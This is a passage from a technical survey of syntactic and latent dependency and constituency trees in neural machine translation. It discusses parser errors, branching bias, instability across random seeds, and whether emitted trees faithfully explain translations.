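Other errors arise because the parser attaches words before later ones are available. In the transition-temperature tree, "temperature" is the subject of "has". That would be correct in "The transition temperature has a maximum", but here "has" is an auxiliary of "realized", which comes three words later. In the other tree, for "And, the critical current was estimated from the magnetization measurement", the model attached "the" to "magnetization", which would be correct if the sentence ended there. In the Japanese source,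 the word for "measurement" directly follows the word for "magnetization", so the decoder state could have supplied the missing information, but either it did not or the parser failed to use it.

Not knowing the next word does not explain every premature action. In the same sentence, the model attached "from" to "estimated" and took "from" off the stack before it had an object. English prepositions almost always need an object, so the model could have avoided this mistake without knowing the next word. It then wrongly attached "estimated" to "magnetization", which also prevented the final full stop from getting its correct head.

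Unknown words can force the model to guess a label. In the Japanese-English experiment, the placeholder UNK replaced every English word that occurred only once in the training data. If the model outputs "the UNK current", UNK could stand for an adjective or a noun, and the correct label depends on which. Newer translation models mostly avoid this problem by splitting rare words into pieces. Htut and colleagues' models, for instance, split "green-light" into three pieces. Splitting requires a rule for where the pieces belong in the tree, so Htut and colleagues had to add one to their reference trees.

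Arc-standard actions cannot produce crossing arcs, so they rule out some correct trees. In the sentence about the canceled JetBlue flight, a decoder might attach "which was already late" to "morning", regardless of what it had learned about relative clauses. Inostroza and colleagues' parser, which has the same restriction, had an LAS of 89.5% in Portuguese but 60.9% in Turkish. They suspect that crossing arcs and Turkish's complex word forms both contributed to the gap, but they did not test a version without the restriction.

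Finally, some apparent errors are only differences in convention. Inostroza and colleagues use the sentence "From the AP comes this story", where AP is a news agency. Three schemes analyse its first phrase differently.

| Word | Head in the Stanford scheme | Head in Universal Dependencies | Head in the 2025 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| From | comes | AP | none; its meaning becomes a feature of "AP" |
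| the | AP | AP | none; its meaning becomes a feature of "AP" |
| AP | From | comes | comes |

The choice of scheme also changes the scores of Eriguchi's trees. In the transition-temperature tree, "over" depends on "K" and "K" depends on "realized". Both heads are wrong in the thesis's convention but right in Universal Dependencies, so switching to Universal Dependencies raises the number of correct heads from five to seven of eleven. In the other tree, the number falls from four to three of twelve. The two extra correct heads in the first tree are probably luck, because the model learned from trees with the opposite convention and gave both arcs labels that are wrong in either scheme.

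None of these causes explains the "pobj" arc well. SyntaxNet is unlikely to have taught the model that "The" is a preposition, and no continuation of the sentence would make the arc correct. The translation is grammatical, all its words are known, its correct tree has no crossing arcs, and the thesis's sample tree makes nouns the heads of their articles. The simplest explanation is that the model had not learned English noun phrases well enough from 100,000 sentence pairs. Greedy search may have contributed to the error if the correct action was only slightly less probable than the one chosen, but the thesis does not give the probabilities.

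### Wrong trees and faulty translations

Both of Eriguchi's sentences are good English with bad trees. A tree can also look strange only because the translation is faulty. Rosa, Dušek and colleagues (2012) worked on this problem for English-Czech translation in *Using Parallel Features in Parsing of Machine-Translated Sentences*. In their example, a system translated "Some people came later" with the plural subject "lidé" (people) and the singular verb "přišel" (came). The right analysis is still clear, because "lidé" can only be the subject. But an ordinary parser may miss it, since Czech word order is fairly free and parsers rely on matching word endings to find subjects.

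Rosa and colleagues adapted a parser in two ways. First, they gave it information from the English source. An ordinary parser analysed the English sentence, and another program matched its words with the Czech ones. For each possible Czech arc, the adapted parser received the parts of speech and dependency labels of the matching English words, and whether an arc linked them too. The English information is only a hint because the languages differ. Czech uses the single word "autem" for "by car", and in their example the arc from the verb to "autem" has no direct English counterpart.

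Second, they damaged the training data on purpose. They machine-translated English sentences into Czech, compared the results with human translations, and counted how often each grammatical form turned into another. They then introduced the same kinds of errors into annotated Czech sentences, changing about 20% of the words' grammatical tags but keeping the original trees. The parser could learn from these sentences to find the right structure despite wrong endings.

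Rosa and colleagues considered the correct tree of an ungrammatical sentence "not well defined", so they did not score the trees directly. They used the adapted parser in Depfix, a program that corrects grammatical mistakes in translations, and asked people to compare the corrected sentences. Replacing an ordinary parser with the adapted one changed the output for 211 of 1,000 sentences from a 2011 test set. One annotator preferred the new version in 120 cases and the old one in 65, and a second preferred the new version in 107 and the old one in 56. This is indirect evidence that the trees improved. When Rosa and colleagues inspected a small number of trees, they also found that the adapted parser was often better at finding subjects and matching adjectives with their nouns.

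Their work suggests a way to tell the two problems apart. One would first judge the translation without looking at its tree, using the source sentence to establish the intended meaning. If the translation is grammatical, errors in the tree can't be attributed to it. If the translation has a small mistake, such as a wrong verb ending, one can correct the mistake and annotate the corrected sentence. If the decoder's tree has the same arcs as this annotation, the tree is good even though the sentence is not. If the correction has to rearrange most of the words, there may be no correct tree to compare with.

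A parser that recovers the intended structure is useful for correcting translations, but it can be unsuitable for evaluating an explanation. In Wu and colleagues' example of a faulty translation, foreigners who attack the Venezuelan government "is facing serious consequences". A linguist, or an adapted parser, would make "foreigners" the subject, but the sentence is also compatible with a tree that makes "government" the subject. If the decoder wrote "is" because it had treated "government" as the subject, that second tree would be linguistically wrong but faithful, and the correct tree would not show the reason for the mistake.

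### Errors that would mislead a reader

Suppose a tree attaches "The" to "temperature" but labels it a noun modifier instead of a determiner. The reader can see that "The" is an article and still learns that it belongs to "temperature", so the error hardly matters.

A wrong subject is much more serious. In Eriguchi's second tree, the subject of "estimated" is "And", and the real subject, "current", depends on "And". Someone using the tree to find what the model had identified as the thing estimated would get a nonsensical answer. Yet UAS counts "And" as correct, because it does depend on "estimated" and only its label is wrong. LAS penalizes this error exactly as much as the mislabelled article.

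The error looks less serious when judged by the whole phrase than by the single arc. "And" and its descendants form "And, the critical current", which is the right subject with an extra word and comma at the front. The model may have found roughly where the subject begins and ends without identifying its main word. The subject error in the other tree is milder. "Temperature" depends on "has", which depends on "realized", so a reader can still tell which noun goes with the verb.

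Absurd errors may also do less harm than plausible ones. Few readers would accept "And" as a subject, but they couldn't tell from the English words alone that "with" had the wrong head in "I see a girl with a telescope". They could then mistake a guess copied from the teacher parser for the model's understanding of the source.

Researchers who want to use emitted trees as explanations should therefore report labeled accuracy separately for roots, subjects, objects and prepositional attachments.

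## Trees learned from translation alone

Some translation models learn latent trees from sentence pairs alone. They have no parser's trees to copy, so an accurate latent tree would be stronger evidence of what a model learns from translation than the trees of SD-NMT or NMT+RNNG.

A latent tree can look right for reasons unrelated to learning. English phrases tend to branch to the right, as in [She [wrote [a letter]]], so a procedure that always builds right-branching trees finds many English phrases without any training. A tree may also look right because researchers rewarded certain tree shapes, or because a single training run produced good trees by chance.

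### Trees with built-in rewards

An early attempt, *Towards Neural Machine Translation with Latent Tree Attention* (Bradbury and Socher, 2017), uses RNNGs without phrase labels for both the encoder and the decoder. The model reads and writes single characters, so it has to discover words as well as phrases. It learns by reinforcement, sampling parsing actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that lead to good predictions. Training also rewards a one-to-one match between German and English phrases.

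On German-English image captions, the model scored 28.5 BLEU, compared with 32.0 for an ordinary character-level model. Bradbury and Socher describe its trees as a reasonable segmentation and shallow parse but report no accuracy score for them. In their random sample, one tree correctly groups "Ein Radfahrer" (a cyclist), while another groups "Ein Bauarbeiter in einem schwarzen" (a construction worker in a black) and leaves "T-Shirt" out of the group.

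Some of the structure in these trees comes from rewards and penalties rather than from translation. Bradbury and Socher added them to keep training from getting stuck on trivial trees. The model lost a point whenever it closed a phrase with only one part, or opened or closed two phrases in a row, and it gained points for phrases with several parts.

### Head probabilities for the source sentence

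*Inducing Grammars with and for Neural Machine Translation* (Tran and Bisk, 2018) used no such rewards. Its latent trees describe the source sentence, not the translation, so they are evidence of what a model needs to learn about the source language.

The encoder computes a score φᵢⱼ for each pair of source words, which measures how well word i would serve as the head of word j. A word's score with itself is its score as the root. The probability of a whole tree z is

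p(z | x) = exp(sum of the scores of z's arcs and root) / Z

where Z is the same exponential added up over all possible trees. The probability βᵢⱼ that word i is the head of word j is the total probability of the trees that contain this arc.

"She reads books" has nine possible trees, counting those with crossing arcs. If every score is 0, each tree has weight 1 and the weights sum to Z = 9. Each arc appears in three trees, so its probability is 3/9, or 1/3. If training then raises the score of the arc from "reads" to "She" to log 4, the three trees with that arc each have weight 4. Z becomes 6 + 3 × 4 = 18, and the arc's probability rises to 12/18, or 2/3.

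Listing the trees soon becomes impossible, since a 20-word sentence has 20¹⁹ of them. The matrix-tree theorem avoids the list by giving Z as the determinant of a matrix with one row and one column per word. In this example,

| | She | reads | books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| reads | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| books | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The root weights replace the row for "She". In the other rows, the diagonal entry is the total weight of the word's possible heads, and every other entry is minus the weight of the row's word as head of the column's word. The determinant is 18, as before, and the inverse of the matrix gives all the arc probabilities at once. These calculations are differentiable, so training can use translation errors to adjust the scores.

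Each source word then gets a second vector, the average of its possible heads' vectors weighted by β. When the decoder attends to a word, it retrieves this head vector with the same attention weights. A gate controls how much of it gets through:

d̂ = d ⊙ σ(W h)

Here d is the retrieved head vector, h is the decoder's hidden state, W contains learned weights, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Tran and Bisk found that the gate opened widest when the decoder was about to write a verb.

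Tran and Bisk give the example "The boy sitting next to the girls ordered a coffee". German needs the singular verb "bestellte", not the plural "bestellten", so the decoder would benefit from information about "boy" when it translates "ordered". In a standard tree, "ordered" is the head of "boy". But this model passes information from heads to dependents, so the useful arc goes from "boy" to "ordered". In the tree they show, the model makes "the boy" the head of "ordered".

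Extracting a tree involves adding up the scores for the pieces of each word and running the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which finds the tree with the highest total score (the maximum spanning tree). Choosing the best head for each word separately could produce a cycle, such as two words that are each other's head. The extracted tree simplifies what the decoder used. If a word has two possible heads with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, both contribute almost equally to its head vector, but only one can appear in the tree.

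### Accuracy and the target language

Tran and Bisk compared the extracted trees with gold trees from Universal Dependencies, ignoring punctuation. Directed accuracy is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). Undirected accuracy also counts a link as correct if its head and dependent are swapped. The baseline links neighbouring words in a chain, using whichever direction scores better.

| Source and target | Directed, model | Directed, chain | Undirected, model | Undirected, chain |
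|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.8 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 40.9 |
| English to Russian | 33.1 | 34.0 | 48.9 | 40.9 |
| German to English | 21.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| Russian to English | 24.8 | 32.9 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| Russian to Arabic | 28.9 | 32.9 | 50.4 | 47.3 |

The model never beat the chain on directed accuracy. On undirected accuracy, it beat the chain for three of the five language pairs, including by 8.0 points for English to Russian. But a version that didn't require the head weights to form a tree did about as well on that pair, with 35.2% directed and 48.5% undirected accuracy, so the tree constraint does not explain the good result.

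The target language considerably affected the quality of the trees. The model's English trees were better when it translated into Russian than into German, and its Russian trees were better when it translated into Arabic than into English. Tran and Bisk attribute this to the rich word forms of Russian and Arabic, which require the model to keep track of agreement. The amount of training data cannot explain the difference in the English trees, because the model had 5.9 million sentence pairs for German and only 2.1 million for Russian. It could help explain the difference in the Russian trees, since the Russian-Arabic collection was about five times as large as the Russian-English one. The collections also covered different kinds of text.

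Better trees did not improve the translations. A "hard" variant gave each word the vector of its most probable head instead of a weighted average.

| Source and target | Directed accuracy, soft | Directed accuracy, hard | BLEU, no latent tree | BLEU, soft | BLEU, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English (2016 test) | 21.5 | 26.3 | 33.16 | 33.73 | 33.38 |
| Russian to English | 24.8 | 23.2 | 30.17 | 30.41 | 29.98 |
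| Russian to Arabic | 28.9 | 30.3 | 37.04 | 37.49 | 37.33 |

The hard variant had more accurate trees in two of these three cases but lower BLEU in all three, so one can't use BLEU to judge the trees. The lower scores don't show that accurate trees harm translation, because the hard variant also discards information about every other possible head.

Tran and Bisk give three reasons why their trees differ from standard annotation. First, the encoder's vector for a word also summarises its neighbours, so attaching a verb to "the" may give the model nearly the same information as attaching it to "boy", although only one is correct under Universal Dependencies. Second, the model often links each verb directly to its subject. In a sentence where "I" is the subject of both "went" and "was", Universal Dependencies links the second verb to the first. Third, a head in this model is roughly a word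 that is "helpful when translating", so an arc can point the opposite way from the standard one. Some arcs also matter less for translation, because the model makes little use of an arc when the gate is nearly closed. Tran and Bisk therefore expect reliable fragments rather than complete parses.

These differences could explain why the model does better against the chain on undirected accuracy than on directed accuracy. But Tran and Bisk did not count how many errors each difference accounts for, and German to English needs no such explanation, since the model scored below the chain on both measures.

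### When the encoder makes the tree unnecessary

Bastings, Aziz and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Latent Sentence Structure in Neural Machine Translation*, tested when a translation model makes use of latent structure. One component of their model gives every source word a set of weights over possible heads, and training pushes most of the weight onto one head. A separate component translates with the help of the resulting graph. They kept the first component the same and varied the encoder of the second. These are the results for English to Japanese:

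| Encoder | BLEU without graph | BLEU with graph | Average distance to the most likely head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors with positions | 18.1 | 24.3 | 3.8 |
| Convolutional network with a five-word window | 24.6 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| LSTM | 28.7 | 29.1 | 2.0 |

The graph helped the weaker encoders much more than the LSTM encoder, whose BLEU score changed by between −0.4 and +0.4 points across the four language directions tested. Bastings and colleagues inspected the LSTM encoder's graphs and found that they had become largely trivial. They conclude that the LSTM already captures relations between distant words, which the other encoders have to get from the graph.

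In this experiment, the model that translated best had the least informative graph, so a trivial tree is not evidence that a model knows no syntax. Bastings and colleagues couldn't measure how syntactic the useful graphs were, because the graphs linked pieces of words and there were no gold trees to compare them with.

### Latent trees in the decoder

Htut and colleagues put the latent tree on the target side, where NMT+RNNG and SD-NMT also have their trees. They adapted two language models as decoders, PRPN (the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network) and ON-LSTM (an LSTM with "ordered neurons"). Both have latent constituency trees rather than dependency trees.

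PRPN uses the most recent words to compute a syntactic distance for the gap before each word. A large distance suggests a boundary between large phrases. When the decoder uses information from earlier words, a gap with a larger distance than the current one blocks access to everything before it. ON-LSTM orders the units of its hidden state and erases a larger block of them when a larger phrase ends. In both designs, the quantities that define the tree also affect which word the decoder predicts next.

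The researchers used forced decoding on the human translations in the test set and scored the trees against the Stanford Parser's. They trained each model five times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. For word-based German-English models, the results were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | Median BLEU | Median F1 | Highest F1 |
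|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM decoder | 26.1 (0.3) | | |
| PRPN decoder | 29.6 (0.5) | 53.0 (15.2) | 56.1 |
| PRPN trained only as an English language model | | 44.6 (3.0) | 48.4 |

Tran and Bisk's chain was competitive with their trees, but an F1 of 53.0 is well above chance. On newspaper text annotated with trees by experts, random trees scored 21.3 and the PRPN decoder had a median of 43.7. The German-English decoder with the median F1 found 62.8% of the noun phrases and 64.8% of the prepositional phrases that the Stanford Parser marked.

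The standard deviation of 15.2 is the most important number in the table. With a median of 53.0 and a maximum of 56.1, five runs can vary this much only if at least one of them scored below 28. Yet the standard deviation of BLEU was only 0.5. A researcher who trained the model once could therefore get high-scoring or low-scoring trees, and could tell little about which from the translation score. Because a tree from a single run might reflect the random seed more than the translation task, claims about what a model learns from translation need several runs, including the low-scoring ones.

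The spread also weakens the comparison with language modelling. Htut and colleagues conclude that translation provides a richer signal for learning trees. On the newspaper text, where they replaced the source sentence with an end-of-sentence marker, the translation decoder's median was 6.6 points higher than that of a language model trained on the same English sentences. But the standard deviations were 13.2 and 8.5, and the best runs were almost equal, at 46.9 and 46.8.

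Splitting words into pieces reduced the spread for PRPN, whose median F1 for German-English was then 47.0, with a standard deviation of 2.4. ON-LSTM remained unstable, with standard deviations between 7.8 and 13.2 for its three layers. Each layer provides a separate tree, and the most accurate layer changed from run to run. When Htut and colleagues trained ON-LSTM as a language model, the second layer was the most accurate in all five runs.

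### Procedures that favour English trees

PRPN and ON-LSTM compute numbers that a separate procedure must convert into a tree. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) showed that the procedure introduced with PRPN, which other researchers also used for ON-LSTM, favours right-branching trees.

The procedure gives each word a score and splits the sentence just before the word with the highest score. It then splits each part the same way. The problem is that the highest-scoring word becomes the first word of the right-hand part and still has the highest score there, so the next split must separate it from the words after it.

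No set of scores can make the procedure produce the correct analysis of "some trees grow branches leftwards", which is [[some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards]]. To separate "some trees" from the rest, "grow" must have the highest score, but the procedure then splits "grow" from "branches leftwards", which breaks up "grow branches". The procedure can produce 13 of the 14 possible binary trees for five words, and 2,327 of 4,862 (48%) for ten.

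With random scores, a phrase at the end of a sentence is twice as likely to appear in the tree as one of the same length at the beginning. This bias toward right-leaning trees suits English. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom estimated that random trees from this procedure would score 19.9 F1 on newspaper text, while those from its mirror image would score 16.8. Trees chosen with equal probability from all binary trees would score 18.3.

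When the same procedure was applied to an ordinary LSTM language model, using the amount of information it forgot at each word as the score, the resulting trees reached 47.0 F1. This is almost the same as the 47.7 for the best layer of ON-LSTM, although nothing in the LSTM's design encouraged it to group words into phrases. The mirror-image procedure reduced the LSTM's F1 to 33.8. That drop is not purely a measure of bias, because the mirror image also places each boundary after the highest-scoring word instead of before it, which may suit the forgetting scores less well.

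In *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) confirmed the bias and offered ways to control it. They reversed the word order of English to obtain a left-branching language, on which an unbiased procedure should do as well as it does on normal English. With random scores, the criticised procedure did 3.22 points better on normal English, but a version that scores the gaps between words differed by only 0.03 points. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom had suggested scoring gaps as one possible repair.

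Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, added an adjustable preference for right-branching trees to their method to measure how much that preference contributed. *Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches* (2023), which describes a parser trained on PRPN's trees, also gives a right-branching bias as the likely reason for PRPN's good scores in English.

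Htut and colleagues used the two models at issue and report no correction for the bias, but an advantage of two or three points on random scores is too small to explain a median of 53.0. They also measured how closely their median runs resembled purely right-branching trees. For German-English, PRPN's F1 against such trees was only 18.5. For Chinese-English, it was 44.3, higher than the 37.9 against the Stanford Parser, so that decoder's trees were closer to a trivial right-branching pattern than to the parser's analysis.

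### Variation between runs in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of language models and autoencoders (networks that compress a sentence and reconstruct it) have found the same instability. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) trained three architectures with latent trees on about 100 million tokens of English. They trained each one three times with the same data and settings, and the trees differed considerably between runs. The three StructFormer runs, for example, agreed with a conventional parser on 23.2%, 25.5% and 14.4% of heads.

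Within a single run, however, the trees soon became stable. After 50,000 training steps, trees from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart agreed at 87 points or more on UAS or F1, depending on the architecture. A run can thus settle on its own way of analysing sentences, which may differ from that of a run with another seed. Arps and colleagues suggest that either the models are at fault or the task of finding one underlying structure is ambiguous.

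In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) train an autoencoder to compress an artificial sentence of two to eight tokens into one vector by merging neighbouring items. Between 1% and 100% of its trees for new sentences were valid under the grammar that generated the sentences, depending only on the random seed, a problem they call a "seed lottery". They therefore trained many models, kept the third of them that agreed most with the others, combined their trees, and trained a new model on those combined trees. On average, 93% of the new model's trees were valid.

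Combining trees from several models is a promising way to find grammar without annotation, but a combined tree describes what the models have in common and may not match the computation of any of them. The final model is trained on these trees, just as SD-NMT was trained on trees from its teacher parser, so its accuracy no longer shows what it would have learned on its own.

Instability between seeds is avoidable. Kemal and Lieck point to DIORA, a 2019 autoencoder that predicts each word from the rest of the sentence. It averaged 55.7 F1 on newspaper text and varied by about half a point between seeds. But DIORA uses the words on both sides of the one it predicts, and a translation decoder does not have the later words when generating a word.

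### Two readings of low accuracy

When a latent tree matches the annotators' tree poorly, the model may have learned no syntax, or it may have learned a useful structure that annotators don't mark. Some evidence supports the second reading. The reversed arc between "boy" and "ordered" makes sense for German agreement, and the better trees for English to Russian suggest that the model adapts its links to what the target language requires. Bastings and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that latent trees that differ from a linguist's can help with a task as much as a parser's trees do.

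This reading can be used to excuse any result, because researchers who decide what counts as useful after seeing the arcs will find some that seem sensible even in a random tree. They would need to state the expected differences in advance, for example by accepting either direction between a subject and its verb, and then check whether accuracy rises more for the learned tree than for a chain or a random tree under the same rules.

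Real syntax can make a tree more useful to a language model than an arbitrary structure would be, at least in one setting. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on text with real parse trees and with purely left- or right-branching ones. The models trained with the trivial trees made worse predictions and scored much worse on a test of grammar. However, a model may fail to discover real syntax without supervision.

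The five German-English runs suggest that PRPN does not need one particular tree to translate well. At least one run had a very different tree from the best run but translated about as well. That run may have relied on another structure, encoded syntax elsewhere in the network (as Bastings and colleagues' LSTM encoder seems to have done), or used less syntax. F1 cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

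If trees from different training runs agreed with each other more than with the gold trees, and more than trees extracted from untrained networks agreed with each other, the shared arcs would be good candidates for structure that the model learns from translation and annotators leave out. Tran and Bisk report only one set of trees for each version of their model, so it is unknown whether another run would also have made "the boy" the head of "ordered".

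## Testing whether the translation depends on the tree

Neither scores against gold trees nor agreement between training runs can show whether a model used its tree to choose words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how well an explanation convinces people. In their example, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the program's actual reasoning.

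Two of their guidelines apply to emitted trees. The first is to keep human judgment and gold labels out of any test of faithfulness. An explanation should also describe how a model reached a wrong output, and gold labels reflect what people think the model should have done. UAS and LAS therefore measure plausibility, however good the gold trees are. The second is to treat "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs testing. Some researchers regarded attention weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that view. SD-NMT's tree also seems to be a built-in explanation because it enters the calculation of each word, but the design alone does not determine how much the words depend on the tree.

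### Accuracy without use, and use without accuracy

An accurate tree can be unfaithful. NMT+RNNG's trees would be unfaithful even if its parser never made a mistake, because the parser is discarded before translation. Suppose one froze the decoder and trained a second parser on top of it, using Universal Dependencies trees. The translations would stay the same, but prepositional phrases would have different heads. The trees would then fail one criterion that Jacovi and Goldberg drew from earlier work, which says that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions.

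*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) tests whether a version of the language model BERT that answers questions about a sentence uses the syntax found in its hidden states. Small networks called probes could read accurate trees from those states. The researchers then altered the states until the probe's tree for a sentence like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" switched from one reading to the other. If the model used that syntax, its answer to "Who had the telescope?" should have switched too, but the choice of tree had little consistent effect on the answer. Tucker and colleagues conclude that this model may not use the syntax that the probes detect, though they acknowledge that the result is not proof.

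Conversely, a decoder can use a linguistically worthless tree to produce its translation. For example, a decoder might always split its sentence in half, regardless of grammar, and choose each word using that word's place in the resulting tree. A linguist would reject the tree, but it would still describe part of what the decoder did.

### TrDec and trees without syntax

*A Tree-based Decoder for Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2018) introduces TrDec, which can generate a translation along any tree of phrases. This allowed the researchers to compare syntactic and meaningless trees in the same network.

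TrDec has two recurrent networks. The rule network builds the tree from the top, using rules collected from the training trees. When it reaches a slot for words, the word network fills the slot and ends with an end-of-phrase symbol. "The cat eats fish." begins like this:

1. ROOT → S
2. S → NP VP PUNC (a noun phrase, a verb phrase and punctuation)
3. NP → a slot for words
4. "The", "cat", end of phrase
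5. VP → a slot for words, followed by another NP

The state of the word network is

sₜ = LSTM([s_parent; wₜ₋₁; cₜ₋₁], sₜ₋₁)

where s_parent is the state of the rule network when it created the current slot, wₜ₋₁ is the vector of the previous word, and cₜ₋₁ is the attention-weighted sum of the encoder vectors. TrDec then predicts the next word from this state together with the rule network's current state, so the tree enters the prediction in two places.

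The researchers trained TrDec on constituency trees from the Ckylark parser, on the same trees with blank labels, and on dependency trees from the Stanford Parser, which they converted into phrases. They also trained it on balanced binary trees, made by repeatedly splitting the sentence into halves. For "She wrote a letter", this gives [[She wrote] [a letter]], which separates the verb from its object.

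For comparison, they trained ordinary recurrent models on several output formats. One used linearised trees like Aharoni and Goldberg's. Another added Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG) tags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours, and a third had blank tags in the same places. The table shows BLEU for translation into English. The Oromo figures are averages over six training runs.

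| Model | Japanese (405,000 pairs) | German (200,000 pairs) | Oromo (6,500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 21.10 | 32.26 | 10.90 |
| Linearised trees | 21.55 | 31.79 | 12.66 |
| CCG tags | 22.44 | 32.84 | 12.55 |
| Blank tags | 21.31 | 33.10 | 11.96 |
| TrDec, constituency trees | 21.59 | 31.93 | 11.43 |
| TrDec, constituency trees with blank labels | 22.72 | 31.21 | 11.35 |
| TrDec, dependency trees | 21.41 | 31.23 | 8.40 |
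| TrDec, balanced binary trees | 23.14 | 32.65 | 13.10 |

In every language, TrDec scored higher with binary trees than with any other kind of tree, and for Japanese and Oromo it outscored every other model. For German, the model with blank tags scored highest, though its lead over TrDec with binary trees was not statistically significant. The top score for each language therefore came from a model that had no syntactic information.

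Comparing a model that uses trees with one that doesn't cannot show that grammar caused an improvement. On Japanese, labelled constituency trees gained 0.49 points over the model without trees, but syntax-free binary trees gained 2.04. The same network must therefore also be tested with syntax-free trees. Wu and colleagues did not run this test when they found that SD-NMT's syntactic context was worth 1.49 points.

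Trees without syntax can also improve the translation of long sentences. On Japanese, TrDec's advantage over the ordinary model grew with sentence length, and binary trees, which encode no syntax, beat constituency trees in every length group. Le and colleagues and Kondo and colleagues both presented better translation of long sentences as a benefit of their syntactic trees, but this improvement alone doesn't show that the syntax helped.

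Binary trees may help by fixing the length of the translation. In the simplest version, the shape of the tree depends only on the number of words, so choosing a shape also sets the length and lets the decoder track its position. TrDec's translations differed more in length from the human ones with constituency trees than with binary trees. Wang and colleagues suggest that syntactic trees make planning harder because sentences of similar length can have trees of very different depth.

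The comparison does not show that grammar is useless. The binary setting used two versions of each tree, which doubled the training data and, according to the paper, slightly improved the results. BLEU combines the benefit of having a tree with the difficulty of predicting it, so a syntactic tree might improve word choice but still lower the score because it is harder to predict. Real CCG tags scored 1.13 points higher than blank ones for Japanese and 0.59 higher for Oromo, but 0.26 lower for German.

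### Phrase types before words

Akoury, Krishna and Iyyer (2019), in *Syntactically Supervised Transformers for Faster Neural Machine Translation*, used syntax to make translation faster. Their model, SynST, first predicts a sequence of phrase types and sizes, such as NP2 PP3 for a two-word noun phrase and a three-word prepositional phrase. It then writes all the words at once. If c is the phrase sequence, the probability of the words is

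p(y | x, c) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | c, x)

No word depends on any other word, so the phrase sequence is the only shared plan that can keep the words consistent. For one German sentence, SynST predicted the sequence NP1 VBD1 NP3 PP2 TO1 VB1 NP4 and produced "Canada was the first country in 2001 to propose photographic warnings". When the researchers replaced this sequence with the one from the human translation, SynST produced "to make photographic warnings available in 2001", with the date at the end.

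To measure how closely the words follow the plan, Akoury and colleagues ran an external parser on SynST's German translations of English talks and extracted the phrases. They did the same with the human translations to get a reference parse.

| Comparison | F1 | Identical sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted phrases and reference parse | 69.64 | 5.24% |
| Parse of the output and reference parse | 79.16 | 5.94% |
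| Parse of the output and predicted phrases | 89.90 | 43.10% |

A sentence has many good translations with different phrases, so the low score in the top row is not necessarily a fault. The bottom row, which is the relevant one for faithfulness, shows that SynST's words mostly fit the phrases it predicted, even when those phrases differ from the human translation's. But in more than half of the sentences, either the words depart from the predicted phrases somewhere or the parser misread the sentence. The output also resembles the human translation more than the predicted phrases do, which Akoury and colleagues interpret as the word decoder correcting mistakes in the prediction. Where it makes such corrections, the predicted phrases misdescribe the translation.

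The plan and the words could agree simply because both come from the same English sentence, so changing the plan is a better test. Replacing the predicted phrases with the reference ones raised BLEU from 23.8 to 41.5. This shows that the translation depends on the plan, though the reference phrases also reveal the length and word order of the human translation. When the researchers trained SynST on phrase sizes without types, BLEU fell to 8.19.

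Phrase labels thus had a large effect in SynST and no consistent effect in TrDec, probably because TrDec's word network has the previous words, while SynST has to coordinate its words through the plan. Similarly, Bastings and colleagues found that a latent graph on the source side helped weak encoders much more than it helped an LSTM. SynST's dependence on its plan also hurt its score, which was about six points below an ordinary transformer's 30.00 on the same test, although SynST was nearly four times as fast.

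### Returning the partial tree to a transformer

In a transformer, the tree can influence words without replacing the usual connections between them. Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Enhancing the Transformer Decoder with Transition-based Syntax*, trained a transformer to write arc-standard actions among its words. For the German "John löschte die Kohlen", the decoder writes "John put" and then an action that makes "John" the subject of "put". It then writes "the coals" and two actions that attach "the" to "coals" and make "coals" the object of "put". Finally, it writes "out" and attaches it to "put" as a particle.

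After each step, a program replays the actions and gives the resulting partial tree back to the decoder. The decoder also recomputes the vectors of earlier words, so the arc from "put" to "out" can change the vector for "put" from meaning "place" to meaning "extinguish".

They tried two ways of supplying the tree. In the version called PARENT, one of the eight attention heads (parallel attention calculations) lets each word attend only to itself and its grammatical head. The other version uses a graph convolutional network, which updates each word's vector with those of its neighbours in the tree. Learned gates in this network can reduce the influence of an arc. These are the average BLEU scores over three years of news tests:

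| Decoder | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 18.47 | 21.45 |
| Earlier words recomputed, no tree | 18.44 | 21.48 |
| Actions written out, tree not returned | 18.64 | 21.99 |
| Graph network without labels or gates | 18.77 | 22.07 |
| Graph network without labels | 18.90 | 22.07 |
| Full graph network | 19.07 | 22.17 |
| PARENT | 19.09 | 22.12 |

The actions already determine the tree, so feeding it back to the decoder adds no information and only makes the structure easier to use. The graph network scored 0.43 points higher into German and 0.18 higher into English than writing out the actions alone. Recomputing earlier words without a tree made almost no difference. Labels contributed little, but Choshen and Abend caution that their graph network uses labels inefficiently and that the decoder can also get them from the written actions.

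Choshen and Abend included gates so that the decoder could discount wrong arcs. On 34 of 40 measures of difficult syntax, the version without gates did worse than the version that lacked only labels. But the gates may also make the tree a less faithful explanation, because a decoder that can discount an arc may emit one that has hardly any effect on its words.

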